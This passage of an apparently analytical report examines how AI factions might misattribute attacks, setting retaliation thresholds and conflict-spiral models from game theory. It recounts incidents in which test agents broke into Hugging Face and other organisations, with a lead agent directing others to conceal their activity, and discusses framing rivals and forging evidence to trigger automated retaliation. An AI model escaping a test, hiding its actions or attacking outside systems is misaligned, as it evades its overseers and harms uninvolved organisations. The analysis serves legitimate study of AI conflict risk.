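In the third case, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN published the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

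*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like the military's usual product. Later readers had no obvious sign that the central finding had come from a chatbot.

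US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft had already taken off, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Then officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation.

Human checking therefore stopped the boarding, but very late, and only because officials could still compare the conclusion with the original intelligence. They could not have relied on a standard procedure to catch the error. CNN found that different parts of the military and intelligence community used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

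CNN based its account on four anonymous sources. US Central Command had not commented when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but this is a judgement about how China would have responded, and boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war.

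Still, a boarding would have given China its own attribution problem. Chinese officials would have had to decide whether the Americans had made an honest mistake or invented the nuclear cargo as a pretext. The United States could truthfully have blamed a chatbot's error, but that is also a convenient excuse, and the proof was in classified files that American officials would have been reluctant to share.

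### How close these cases came to a mistaken conflict

The Hugging Face and Australian cases were accidents, at least from OpenAI's point of view, but the victims could have seen them as attacks. In the ship case, no one had attacked the United States, and the AI system itself produced the accusation. An AI faction could face both dangers at once if it used one unreliable system to interpret the behaviour of another.

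The lack of retaliation in the first two cases is only weak evidence that victims will hold back. Hugging Face had no suspect until 20 July and, as a company, it reports break-ins to the police. OpenAI itself told Australia who was responsible and said that nobody had intended the access. Neither victim had to decide whether to strike a suspect who denied responsibility. The US military, by contrast, had a suspect and the means to act, and its forces were already moving when officials found the mistake.

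Attribution also depended in large part on OpenAI's admissions, and a hostile faction would have had strong reasons to stay silent. As with successful false flags, nobody can count the cases in which the culprit never admitted responsibility.

The nearest thing to an AI faction in these incidents was the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. One lead agent often assigned others to conceal their activities. This comes much closer to a dangerous collective agent than anything Hammond and colleagues knew of early in 2025. But the agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and their target was a company run by people. Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion, but there was no rival AI faction deciding whether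 to retaliate.

When an AI agent breaks in somewhere, investigators now have good reason to consider whether it escaped from a test. This has happened to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Smalley and Greig report that Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. Knowing this could keep a victim from assuming malice too quickly. But it also gives a real attacker a more believable excuse, because a faction caught sabotaging a rival can now say that one of its models got out during a test.

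## When should a system retaliate if it is unsure who attacked?

Unlike the victims in 2026, faction A has a suspect that denies responsibility. The suspect is B, because A's records of the fire contain traces of B's tools. A has to estimate the probability that B is guilty and decide whether it is high enough to justify an attack.

### What traces of B's tools prove

A can make the estimate with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. A starts with a prior for each explanation, which is the probability it gave that explanation before looking at the records. It multiplies each prior by the chance of finding these traces if that explanation were true, then divides by the total for all the explanations. For a cause *H* and evidence *E*:

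P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ P(*E*)

The table works this out with hypothetical figures.

| Cause | Prior | Chance of traces pointing to B | Prior × chance | Probability given the traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 10% |
| Human acting alone | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4% |
| Rival (B) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 49% |
| Third party (C) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 37% |
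| Total | 1.00 | | 0.122 | 100% |

Such traces would rarely appear after an accident, though B's software might have reached A's machines for an innocent reason. If B attacked, it would try to remove the traces, so it would leave them only 60 percent of the time. If C attacked, it would want A to find traces of B and would succeed 90 percent of the time.

B is now the most likely culprit, but it is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. In 1,000 such fires, A would find these traces 122 times. B would be guilty in 60 of those and innocent in 62, and C would have framed B in 45 of those 62.

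The traces make it about five times as probable that B attacked, but more than seven times as probable that C did. Someone framing B is more likely to leave such clues than B is, so finding them should also raise A's suspicion of a frame-up. If A never considered framing, it would put the probability of B's guilt at 78 percent. If A considered framing but lowered C's prior from 5 percent to 1 percent, and raised the prior for an accident by the same amount, it would put that probability at 69 percent. A has little basis for choosing between 1 and 5 percent, since nobody knows how common successful false flags are.

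Evidence that is hard to forge helps much more. Suppose A searches for secret keys that only B should hold. A would find them half the time if B were guilty, 5 percent of the time if C had framed B, and 1 percent of the time otherwise. If A finds the keys, the probability that B is guilty rises to about 93 percent, assuming the keys and the earlier traces are independent clues. If A finds nothing, the probability that B is guilty falls to about 33 percent, and C becomes the leading suspect at 48 percent.

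### The retaliation threshold

Let *p* be the probability that B is guilty. Striking a guilty B leaves A better off by *b* than doing nothing, perhaps because it prevents further attacks. Striking an innocent B leaves A worse off by *c*. (The small letters are amounts, to keep them apart from the factions.) A's expected gain from striking is then

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

which is positive only if

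*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

The right-hand side is the retaliation threshold. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 3, the threshold is 3/5, or 60 percent. At 49 percent, A can expect to lose about half a unit by striking, so it should hold back. But if A had not considered that C might have framed B, the same evidence would have led it to believe that B was 78 percent likely to be guilty, and it would attack with the same stakes.

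| Benefit of striking the guilty (*b*) | Cost of striking the innocent (*c*) | Threshold | A's best choice at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 60% | Hold back |
| 20 | 30 | 60% | Hold back |
| 2 | 8 | 80% | Hold back |
| 4 | 3 | 43% | Strike |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | Strike |

The decision depends only on the ratio of *b* to *c*, so multiplying both by the same factor does not change it. A faction that fears a devastating second attack has a large *b* and may rationally strike a suspect that is probably innocent. If a faction's rival could destroy it in return, *c* is large, and the faction needs to be nearly certain who attacked before it retaliates.

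Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes the original medical version, by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the formula above in another form. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

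The comparison with medicine is limited because a rival, unlike a disease, can imitate another rival to mislead the defender, and can attack more often when defenders grow cautious about retaliating.

### Why one aggressive attacker emboldens the rest

Baliga and colleagues built a model in which attackers respond to the defender's threshold for retaliating. The model has one defender and any number of possible attackers. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack. It alone knows how much it would gain, and it decides whether to attack. The defender then receives a signal, which may be wrong, representing all its evidence about what happened and who did it. It uses this signal to decide whom to strike, if anyone.

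An attacker loses 1 if the defender strikes it. The defender gains *y* from striking the attacker and *y* − 1, a negative amount, from striking an innocent party. It therefore strikes when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. This is the same retaliation threshold as before, with *b* = *y* and *c* = 1 − *y*. A's figures of 2 and 3 correspond to *y* = 0.4. The defender would still prefer not to be attacked, even if it could be sure of punishing the culprit.

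An attacker goes ahead if its gain outweighs the added risk of punishment. A faction that others would blame anyway adds little to its risk by attacking, so a defender that strikes the usual suspect after every loss gives that suspect less reason not to attack.

In equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their own strategy, and the defender's beliefs match how often each attacker actually attacks. Baliga and colleagues prove that there is only one equilibrium. In this equilibrium, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before, because the defender is now more willing to blame the first attacker and less willing to blame the others.

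Suppose C becomes more active, so that A's prior for C doubles to 10 percent and its prior for an accident falls to 55 percent. The same traces now make B 36 percent likely to be guilty, instead of 49 percent. B can then attack A with less risk of punishment, and if it does, A will have less reason to suspect C. This feedback is limited because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others, so if every attacker doubled its attacks, none would look less guilty.

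A therefore cannot safely deter its rivals one at a time. If it watches only B, C has more opportunity to attack, and C's attacks then make it harder to establish B's guilt. Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 US defence strategy on the same grounds, because it concentrated on China and Russia. As evidence, they note that Russia imitated North Korean hackers at the Olympics and used Iranian tools. Both cases are consistent with the model but don't test it, since nobody knows whether Russia would have attacked less if North Korea and Iran had been less aggressive.

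### When better information makes things worse

Most improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence in this model. Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can tell who carried out the newly detected ones. Baliga and colleagues show that missing an attack can be better than detecting it without being able to identify the attacker, because an ambiguous case makes the defender doubt its evidence against others.

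They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case in which Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first, Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half of its own. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran is certain that Saudi Arabia did it. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76 percent sure that Israel did it, which is just above its threshold for retaliating.

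Then Iran improves its sensors and detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but mistakes them for Saudi ones. It can no longer trust signs of a Saudi attack, so it stops responding to them, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, so Iran stops trusting signs of an Israeli attack too. In the end, Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates.

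Even perfectly reliable new evidence can backfire. In another of their examples, American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but they can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When they don't find it, they doubt that North Korea was responsible and become half as likely to retaliate on weaker evidence. North Korea's rate of attack then rises from a quarter of its opportunities to a third. Faction A's search for B's keys has the same drawback. If A expects to find proof of B's guilt, it will hesitate when the proof is missing, and B may learn not to leave any.

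These results depend on the attackers having some idea of what the defender can detect. If A improved its forensics in secret, it could only gain.

A wider choice of weapons can also weaken deterrence. A defender that acquires a milder form of retaliation may be tempted to use it whenever it is unsure who attacked, so attackers have less to fear. A more destructive weapon always deters better in the model, but Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some objections to such weapons, such as the danger of making first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

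### When the victim keeps quiet

A victim that knows who attacked it may still say nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a "blame game" between one attacker and one victim. Blame can range from a public accusation to a counterattack. An attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, and a victim is "knowledgeable" if it can tell whether the attacker is vulnerable.

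Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain. Blaming one that is not vulnerable has a cost, because the victim looks weak or provokes the attacker further. Doing nothing can also have a cost, for instance if the public is angry. A victim that cannot tell which kind of attacker it faces should assign blame if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(*c* − *n*) / (*b* + *c*)

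where *b* is the gain from effective blame, *c* the cost of futile blame and *n* the cost of inaction. A victim above this threshold is "confident". The table shows what each kind of victim does after an attack.

| Victim | If the attacker is vulnerable | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | Assigns blame | Assigns blame only if inaction would cost more |
| Not knowledgeable, but confident | Assigns blame | Assigns blame |
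| Neither | Stays silent | Stays silent |

Peace is possible only if the attacker is vulnerable and expects to lose more from being blamed than it would gain from attacking. An invulnerable attacker always attacks, because the victim cannot hurt it.

Edwards and colleagues use the model to explain why Syria did not blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew Israel was responsible but had no good way to respond, and an accusation without a response would have shown Syria's weakness. Japan likewise avoided accusing China directly when China cut off rare earth exports to secure the release of a fishing boat captain. By contrast, public anger over the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee made it harder for the US government to stay silent, until it named Russia, although President Obama doubted that shaming would work.

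Iran's initial silence about Stuxnet is harder to interpret. Edwards and colleagues suggest that it would have been rational if Iran thought the attackers were not vulnerable. Baliga and colleagues treat the same silence as a failure to notice the attack. The two accounts cannot both be right about the same month, and an outsider could not have told from Iran's behaviour which one was. Rivals of an AI faction would have the same difficulty, and might attack again because they mistook its restraint for a failure to notice the first attack.

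A may also lose something by doing nothing. If other factions would think it weak for not responding to the fire, and that would be a loss of 1, its retaliation threshold falls from 60 percent to (3 − 1)/5, or 40 percent. At 49 percent confidence, A should now strike. Social pressure can therefore start a war that the evidence alone would not have justified.

The two models lead to different conclusions about the value of attribution. In the blame game, a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, because knowing who attacked doesn't make the attacker easier to hurt. But Edwards and colleagues warn against large inequalities between factions. A faction that can neither identify its attackers nor count on hurting them is likely to become a victim, so it may attack first. They conclude that peace would be more stable if both sides were good at attribution.

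### How well the models fit AI factions

These models may in some ways suit AI factions better than governments. An AI system could calculate expected gains explicitly, whereas a government's choice may depend on an election or a minister's temper. Baliga and colleagues' model also allows for many attackers, which is useful if several AI systems come to share power.

However, the model has no provocateur, because no attacker gains or loses from what happens to the others. In an extension, one attacker can imitate another, and it tends to imitate those that are aggressive and easy to identify, but only to avoid punishment. C also profits if A and B fight, so it might frame B even if A would never have suspected C. The model therefore probably understates how often framing would occur. Edwards and colleagues do consider third parties and accidents. In their model, one false accusation can end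 a peace if the victim has reason to assign blame and the accused then has reason to attack in return.

Deterrence also assumes that somebody chose to attack. OpenAI did not choose to have its agents break into Hugging Face, so a threat could not have dissuaded it, but a threat could have given the company a stronger reason to control its agents. Edwards and colleagues describe a similar policy from 2008, when Israel warned Hamas that it would hold Hamas responsible for all attacks from Gaza, including those by a separate group, Islamic Jihad. Writing in 2017, they judged that Hamas had usually tried to restrain Islamic Jihad.

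Under such a rule, A would hold B responsible for anything that came from B's machines. A would not need to attempt the difficult task of principal attribution, and B would have a strong reason to keep its agents under control. But C could trigger the rule by hijacking one of B's machines. Baliga and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, because an attack's place of origin is weak evidence of who ordered it.

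A more basic problem is that both models require numbers that nobody has. In equilibrium, the defender knows how often each rival attacks. States have decades of experience with one another, but an AI faction might be only a few months old, and its behaviour might change with the next round of training. If A's priors were wrong, it could start a war even if it followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

Both models also stop after one exchange. Factions, however, would be attackers and defenders at once, and a mistaken strike could itself provoke retaliation. Baliga and colleagues point out that misattribution might sometimes limit a conflict, because a faction that cannot tell who attacked it may not retaliate.

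### Automatic self-defence

So far, A has weighed the evidence after the fire. In automatic self-defence, a machine identifies an attack and strikes back without anyone's approval, so its designers must set the threshold for striking back in advance. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish this from decision support, in which a machine advises people, who make the final decision. An AI faction might have no people to consult, and would then have to choose between assessing each event afresh and following a preset rule.

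The main argument for automating retaliation is speed. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, wrote that most cyber defences, as far as they knew, only protected the defender's own systems, for example by disconnecting them. But they expected some states to automate counterattacks, because people might be too slow to take part. A US defence official had already argued that robots waiting for human permission would lose to enemy AI that did not wait. Deeks and colleagues warned that two states with automated responses could be in an armed conflict before either government knew it.

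Setting the threshold requires data on how attacks begin, which are scarce. Deeks and colleagues note that there have been relatively few internationally recognised armed attacks since the UN Charter came into force in 1945. No such data exist for wars between AI factions.

A threshold that is sensible in calm times can also cause a war in a crisis. Suppose that tension with B leads A to raise its prior for an attack by B from 10 to 20 percent and lower its prior for an accident to 50 percent. Given the same traces, the probability that B is guilty is now 67 percent, which is above the 60 percent threshold, so A's system strikes. A may be right to suspect B more during a crisis, but the misidentification of Iraq in 1998 also began with a suspicious trail during a military build-up.

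*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) relays a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet on their border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the Russian robot registers the shots. A human guard might see the man fall and wait a moment. Erskine and Miller argue that states count on this kind of restraint when they judge how an adversary will behave, and that they may misjudge an adversary that has handed the decision to a machine. They cite another scenario, in which an autonomous underwater vehicle does not recognize a warning shot as a warning.

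Someone could also trigger the system on purpose. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker that takes over computers in a third state and uses them against a victim with automated defences. If the attacker chooses computers that run critical infrastructure, the victim's counterattack will do serious damage, and the third state will be under pressure to respond. The attacker could also forge recordings and messages, since the victim's algorithm may use them to assess the threat.

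There is still a good argument for fixing the rule in advance. Baliga and colleagues show that when the defender can commit to a rule beforehand, no attacker attacks more, and some may attack less. The best commitment can mean retaliating less in some cases. In one example, the defender may receive weak or strong evidence of an attack. Without a commitment, it retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. With a commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. The firmer response to strong evidence deters so many attacks that weak evidence becomes more likely to be a false alarm.

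In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) advise the US government to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it isn't. An automatic system could follow such a policy more faithfully than an angry government. But the rule can deter rivals only if they know about it, and a rival that knows exactly which evidence counts as strong also knows what to forge.

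States have so far ruled out automating the decision to use nuclear weapons, where a mistake would do the most harm. Erskine and Miller find broad agreement that people must make this decision, and the American and Chinese presidents endorsed that principle in November 2024. Erskine and Miller add that the principle may mean little if leaders simply approve what a machine recommends.

### Too high or too low

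A faction made up of several agents could set its threshold for retaliation through a voting rule. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition of four members that vote on whether to retaliate, and treats the choice of rule as a trade-off between credible deterrence and the risk of escalation. When two votes were enough, the coalition retaliated after about 92 percent of real attacks, on average across 13 sets of assumptions about the members' judgement. The average excludes a case in which the members did little better than guess.

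The trade-off is easier to see with simpler assumptions. Suppose four agents each vote to retaliate 80 percent of the time after a real attack and 20 percent of the time after an accident, and their errors are independent.

| Votes needed | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 59% |
| 2 | 97% | 18% |
| 3 | 82% | 3% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.2% |

Three votes look like a good compromise mainly because the agents make their mistakes independently. If they were copies of one model and always made the same mistakes, a forgery that deceived one would deceive them all, and they would retaliate after 80 percent of attacks and 20 percent of accidents under any of these rules.

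Rivals would also adapt to whatever rule A chose. With a threshold of 60 percent, A does not strike when the probability that B is guilty is 49 percent, so B has room to attack more. If humans still cause 25 percent of A's losses and C causes 5 percent, B can raise its share from 10 to about 15 percent before the traces of its tools push A over the threshold. If C's share doubles to 10 percent, B can raise its own to about 26 percent. A high threshold therefore encourages attacks by rivals whose attacks could be mistaken for someone else's.

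If A lowers its threshold to 45 percent to stop this, it will strike whenever it finds the traces. In the original 1,000 fires, it would punish B correctly 60 times and attack an innocent B 62 times. C would also learn that it could start a war just by planting some of B's tools.

A does better if it strikes only when it also finds B's keys. It would then retaliate after about 32 of every 1,000 fires, and B would be guilty in 30 of those cases. This avoids nearly all the mistaken wars, but half of the attacks in which B left traces of its tools would go unpunished. B would also have a strong reason to take better care of its keys.

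## How does one mistaken accusation become a lasting conflict?

Suppose A decides that B probably burned A's data centre, and strikes back. If B is innocent, it has been attacked for no reason it can see and must decide whether to retaliate in turn. The retaliation threshold covers only one such decision. Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study a long series of them.

In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For A and B, cooperating means leaving the other's equipment alone, and defecting means sabotaging it. These are the usual payoffs:

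| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

In any given round, A gets more by defecting, whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Yet both would rather they both cooperate than both defect. If the players don't know when the game will end, each can expect the other to punish a defection later. Axelrod (2000) explains that this prospect gives even egoists a reason to cooperate.

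The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won two computer contests against strategies that other people had submitted (Geritz, 2011, *Evolution and the Theory of Games*). However, it is vulnerable to the mistakes players sometimes make.

### One error between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have always cooperated. In round 2 below, a fault starts a fire in A's data centre, and A mistakes it for sabotage by B. The payoffs exclude the damage from the fire.

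| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates, but A believes it defected | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Defects, to punish round 2 | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects, to punish round 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Defects, to punish round 4 | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects, to punish round 5 | 0 | 5 |

From round 3 onwards, A and B take turns attacking, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Every attack after the first is a response to a real one. According to A's records, B started the feud, while according to B's, A did. The same pattern would follow if B really had sabotaged A, but by accident, for instance because one of its agents had escaped from a test.

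Tit-for-tat keeps the attacks equal in size, but real factions might not. If each reply did 20 percent more damage than the attack before it, the tenth reply would do about six times as much damage as the first attack.

The feud lasts until another error interrupts it. Suppose that errors can go either way, so that a player sometimes mistakes an attack for a peaceful act. If the player whose turn it is to retaliate makes the next error, it cooperates and peace returns. If the other player makes it, both defect, and they go on defecting until there is yet another error. Both outcomes are equally likely. Over a very long game, the players therefore spend half their time taking turns, a quarter at peace and a quarter in mutual defection, so each averages

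½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Rarer errors do not raise this long-run average. If each player makes an error in 1 percent of rounds, periods of peace and feuds both last about 50 rounds. At 0.1 percent, both last about 500. Rarer errors also postpone the first feud, which is a benefit if the game is short.

The players' average falls to 1, rather than 2.25, if the only errors make cooperation look hostile. They eventually reach mutual defection and stay there, because nobody ever mistakes an attack for a peaceful act.

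### Forgiveness and contrition

Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared several remedies for noise. One is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates even after the other player has defected. It must forgive often enough to end feuds, but not so often that the other player gains by defecting.

Suppose A forgives a share *g* of B's defections. If B defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gains 5 − 3 = 2 in the first round. In the next round A retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, which costs B 3, since B gets 0 instead of 3. If B cares about the next round as much as this one, cheating does not pay as long as

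3 × (1 − *g*) ≥ 2

so A can forgive at most one defection in three.

If both factions forgive a third of defections, an error leads to two retaliations on average, with about a 13 percent chance of five or more. When each side misreads one peaceful act in a hundred, the long-run average payoff is still about 2.98. Neither side has to find out who was right, since A will sometimes let the matter drop even if it still believes B burned the data centre.

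A faction that forgives more than one in three defections can be exploited. If A forgave half of B's defections, B could defect in every second round and average 3.25, while A averaged 2. If A forgave one in three, B would gain nothing by doing this, but A would still lose. B could also defect in every round, which would give B 2.33 and A 0.67. Since B would earn more by cooperating, it would defect every time only if it cared more about weakening A than about its own payoff.

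In contrite tit-for-tat, a player that defects by accident repairs the mistake by accepting one retaliation without answering it. If one of B's agents sabotages A, A strikes back, B cooperates anyway, and both cooperate from then on. An exploiter gains nothing from this, because A punishes every attack.

However, B can be contrite only if it knows what it has done. For about a week in July 2026, OpenAI did not know that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so it could not have accepted a punishment as deserved. Contrition also fails if A has blamed B wrongly. A thinks its strike was justified, so it is not contrite, while B knows it did nothing to provoke A and hits back, which leads to the same feud as before.

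A third remedy, called Pavlov, is to switch choices whenever the last payoff was low. After A's mistaken strike, B gets 0 and switches to defecting, while A gets 5 and keeps defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

| Strategy of both players | If B attacks by accident | If A misreads a peaceful act | Long-run averages if B always attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Feud until the next error | Feud until the next error | A 1, B 1 |
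| Generous tit-for-tat | Peace after two retaliations on average | Peace after two retaliations on average | A 0.67, B 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Peace after one retaliation | Feud until the next error | A 1, B 1 |
| Pavlov | Peace after one round of mutual attacks | Peace after one round of mutual attacks | A 0.5, B 3 |

In the last column, B has abandoned the strategy and only A still follows it.

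Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, while contrite tit-for-tat did better against those that had. But they studied only errors in carrying out a choice, which contrition can repair. Misattribution is an error in interpreting someone else's conduct, so a faction worried about it has more reason to be generous.

### Fighting when nobody has cheated

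In the feud above, A is wrong about what B did. Players may also fight when they know that nobody did anything wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows this in a model of a cartel. The firms agree to produce less than they would if they competed, which keeps the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if somebody overproduces, but also if demand happens to be weak.

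The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these effects balance, so no firm cheats, and each firm can work out that the others don't either and that a low price is due to weak demand. The firms start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to cheat.

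Green and Porter work out what membership is worth to a firm. Let *m* be its profit in a normal period and *d* its profit during a price war. Let *q* be the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period, *T* − 1 the length of a price war, and β the value today of a profit of 1 in the next period. Then the firm's expected profits are worth

*d* / (1 − β) + (*m* − *d*) / (1 − β + (β − β^*T*) × *q*)

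The first term is what the firm would earn if the price war never ended. The second is the gain from the cartel, which shrinks as price wars become more frequent or longer.

A and B could have a similar arrangement. Suppose they can both see outages on the grid they share but can't tell which ones come from sabotage. An outage happens in 10 percent of rounds if both cooperate and in 60 percent if one of them defects. After any outage, both defect for a fixed number of rounds. If β is 0.9 and the fighting lasts three rounds, a saboteur would gain 2 and lose an average of 1.96 from the risk of triggering it, so sabotage would still be slightly worthwhile. With four rounds, the average loss rises to 2.36, which is enough to deter sabotage.

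With four rounds, nobody commits sabotage, but A and B still spend 29 percent of their time fighting and average 2.43 instead of 3. Neither has misjudged the other. This happens because they cannot distinguish sabotage from bad luck, and better attribution would make most of the fighting unnecessary.

The arrangement works without attribution, which may make it look attractive to AI factions, but they might lack other things it needs. Green and Porter assume that the industry is stable and that firms know much about one another's costs. All the firms also have to see the same price, so that they know when a price war has begun and when it will end. B, however, might never hear about a fire inside A's data centre, so if A responded to the fire with a round of punishment, B would see only an unprovoked attack.

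The fixed length also matters. In an earlier model by Friedman, which Green and Porter describe, firms that suspected cheating went back to competing permanently. That threat is harmless if errors never happen, because nobody has to carry it out. With a 10 percent chance of an innocent outage in each round, A and B would have about ten rounds of peace on average and then fight forever.

### How a mistaken conflict can end

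Rivals may also stop fighting without an agreement. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) argues that when a conflict begins by mistake, both sides eventually stop learning anything about each other from the fighting, which gives them a reason to try peace.

In the model, two groups take turns acting. Each period, a new member of one group acts after seeing only whether the other group's last action looked peaceful or aggressive. Each group is either normal or, with a small probability, permanently hostile. Normal members want to match the action they expect from the other group. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does better in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does. A peaceful act looks aggressive with probability π, but an aggressive act never looks peaceful.

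A single misreading is enough to start a spiral. The member who sees aggression responds with aggression, and the next member of the other group cannot tell that this was only a response. But each round is another opportunity for a misreading, so the chance that an innocent mistake has already started a spiral keeps growing. By round *t* it is 1 − (1 − π)^*t*. If *h* is the initial probability that the other group is hostile, a member who sees aggression in round *t* should revise it to

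*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − (1 − π)^*t*))

The probability that the other group is hostile seems high at first and then falls back towards *h*. Once it is low enough, a member tries a peaceful act even though the other group still looks aggressive. If the other group is normal, peace usually returns. If it is hostile, the fighting goes on until the next attempt.

In the table, *h* is 10 percent. Mutual peace is worth 3, mutual aggression 1, and being peaceful towards an aggressor 0. The last column assumes that both groups are in fact normal.

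| Chance of misreading a peaceful act | Suspicion after seeing aggression in round 1 | A group tries peace again | Share of rounds that look aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | Every 2 rounds | 7.4% |
| 1% | 92% | Every 6 rounds | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 99% | Every 58 rounds | 2.9% |

Reducing misreadings from 1 percent to 0.1 percent hardly changes the time spent in conflict. Spirals start less often, but the groups take much longer to risk peace because apparent aggression is then stronger evidence of hostility. With these payoffs, the share of time spent in conflict never falls below about 2.8 percent, however rare misreadings become. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, in general, the loss from conflict disappears only if misreadings and the groups' initial suspicion of each other both become negligible. Two AI factions with excellent sensors could therefore still have long wars if each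 thought there was a fair chance that the other was hostile.

Conflicts also last longer when initial suspicion is greater or when something increases the losses from being peaceful towards an aggressor. The same mathematics applies if a few provocateurs inside an otherwise normal group, rather than a misreading, cause the initial error.

One of their historical examples is Colombia. After the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948, mobs rioted in Bogotá. The Conservatives saw the riots as a Liberal move against them, and a civil war followed. Peace came under a power-sharing agreement in 1957, and some of the most hard-line leaders helped bring it about. The case fits the model, but many other things changed in Colombia over those years.

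The spiral depends on poor memory. If a group knew that its own action had started the conflict, it would realise that the other side was only responding, and it would stop. AI factions could keep far better records than governments do, which might help B. Its records would show that A struck first and that B had done nothing beforehand, so B might guess that A had made a mistake. But A's records list the fire as an attack by B, and even perfect memory would preserve that error.

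Longer memories make the timing of the model's cycles irregular but do not remove the cycles. If the groups don't know how long they have been interacting, the chance of a peaceful act is the same after each round of apparent aggression. With the figures above and a 1 percent chance of misreading, that chance is about 17 percent. This resembles generous tit-for-tat with half the generosity, and here the forgiveness follows from the players' reasoning about the evidence.

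In this model, however, fighting never weakens either group, so neither can win and each always has a rival left to make peace with. A faction that could destroy its rival in the first few rounds might do so long before it suspected a mistake. The model's players also act only once, so they have no reason to build a reputation. A long-lived faction might learn to expect peace offers and prepare to attack when one comes.

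### How language models responded to accidents

The most relevant experiment so far is a series of simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

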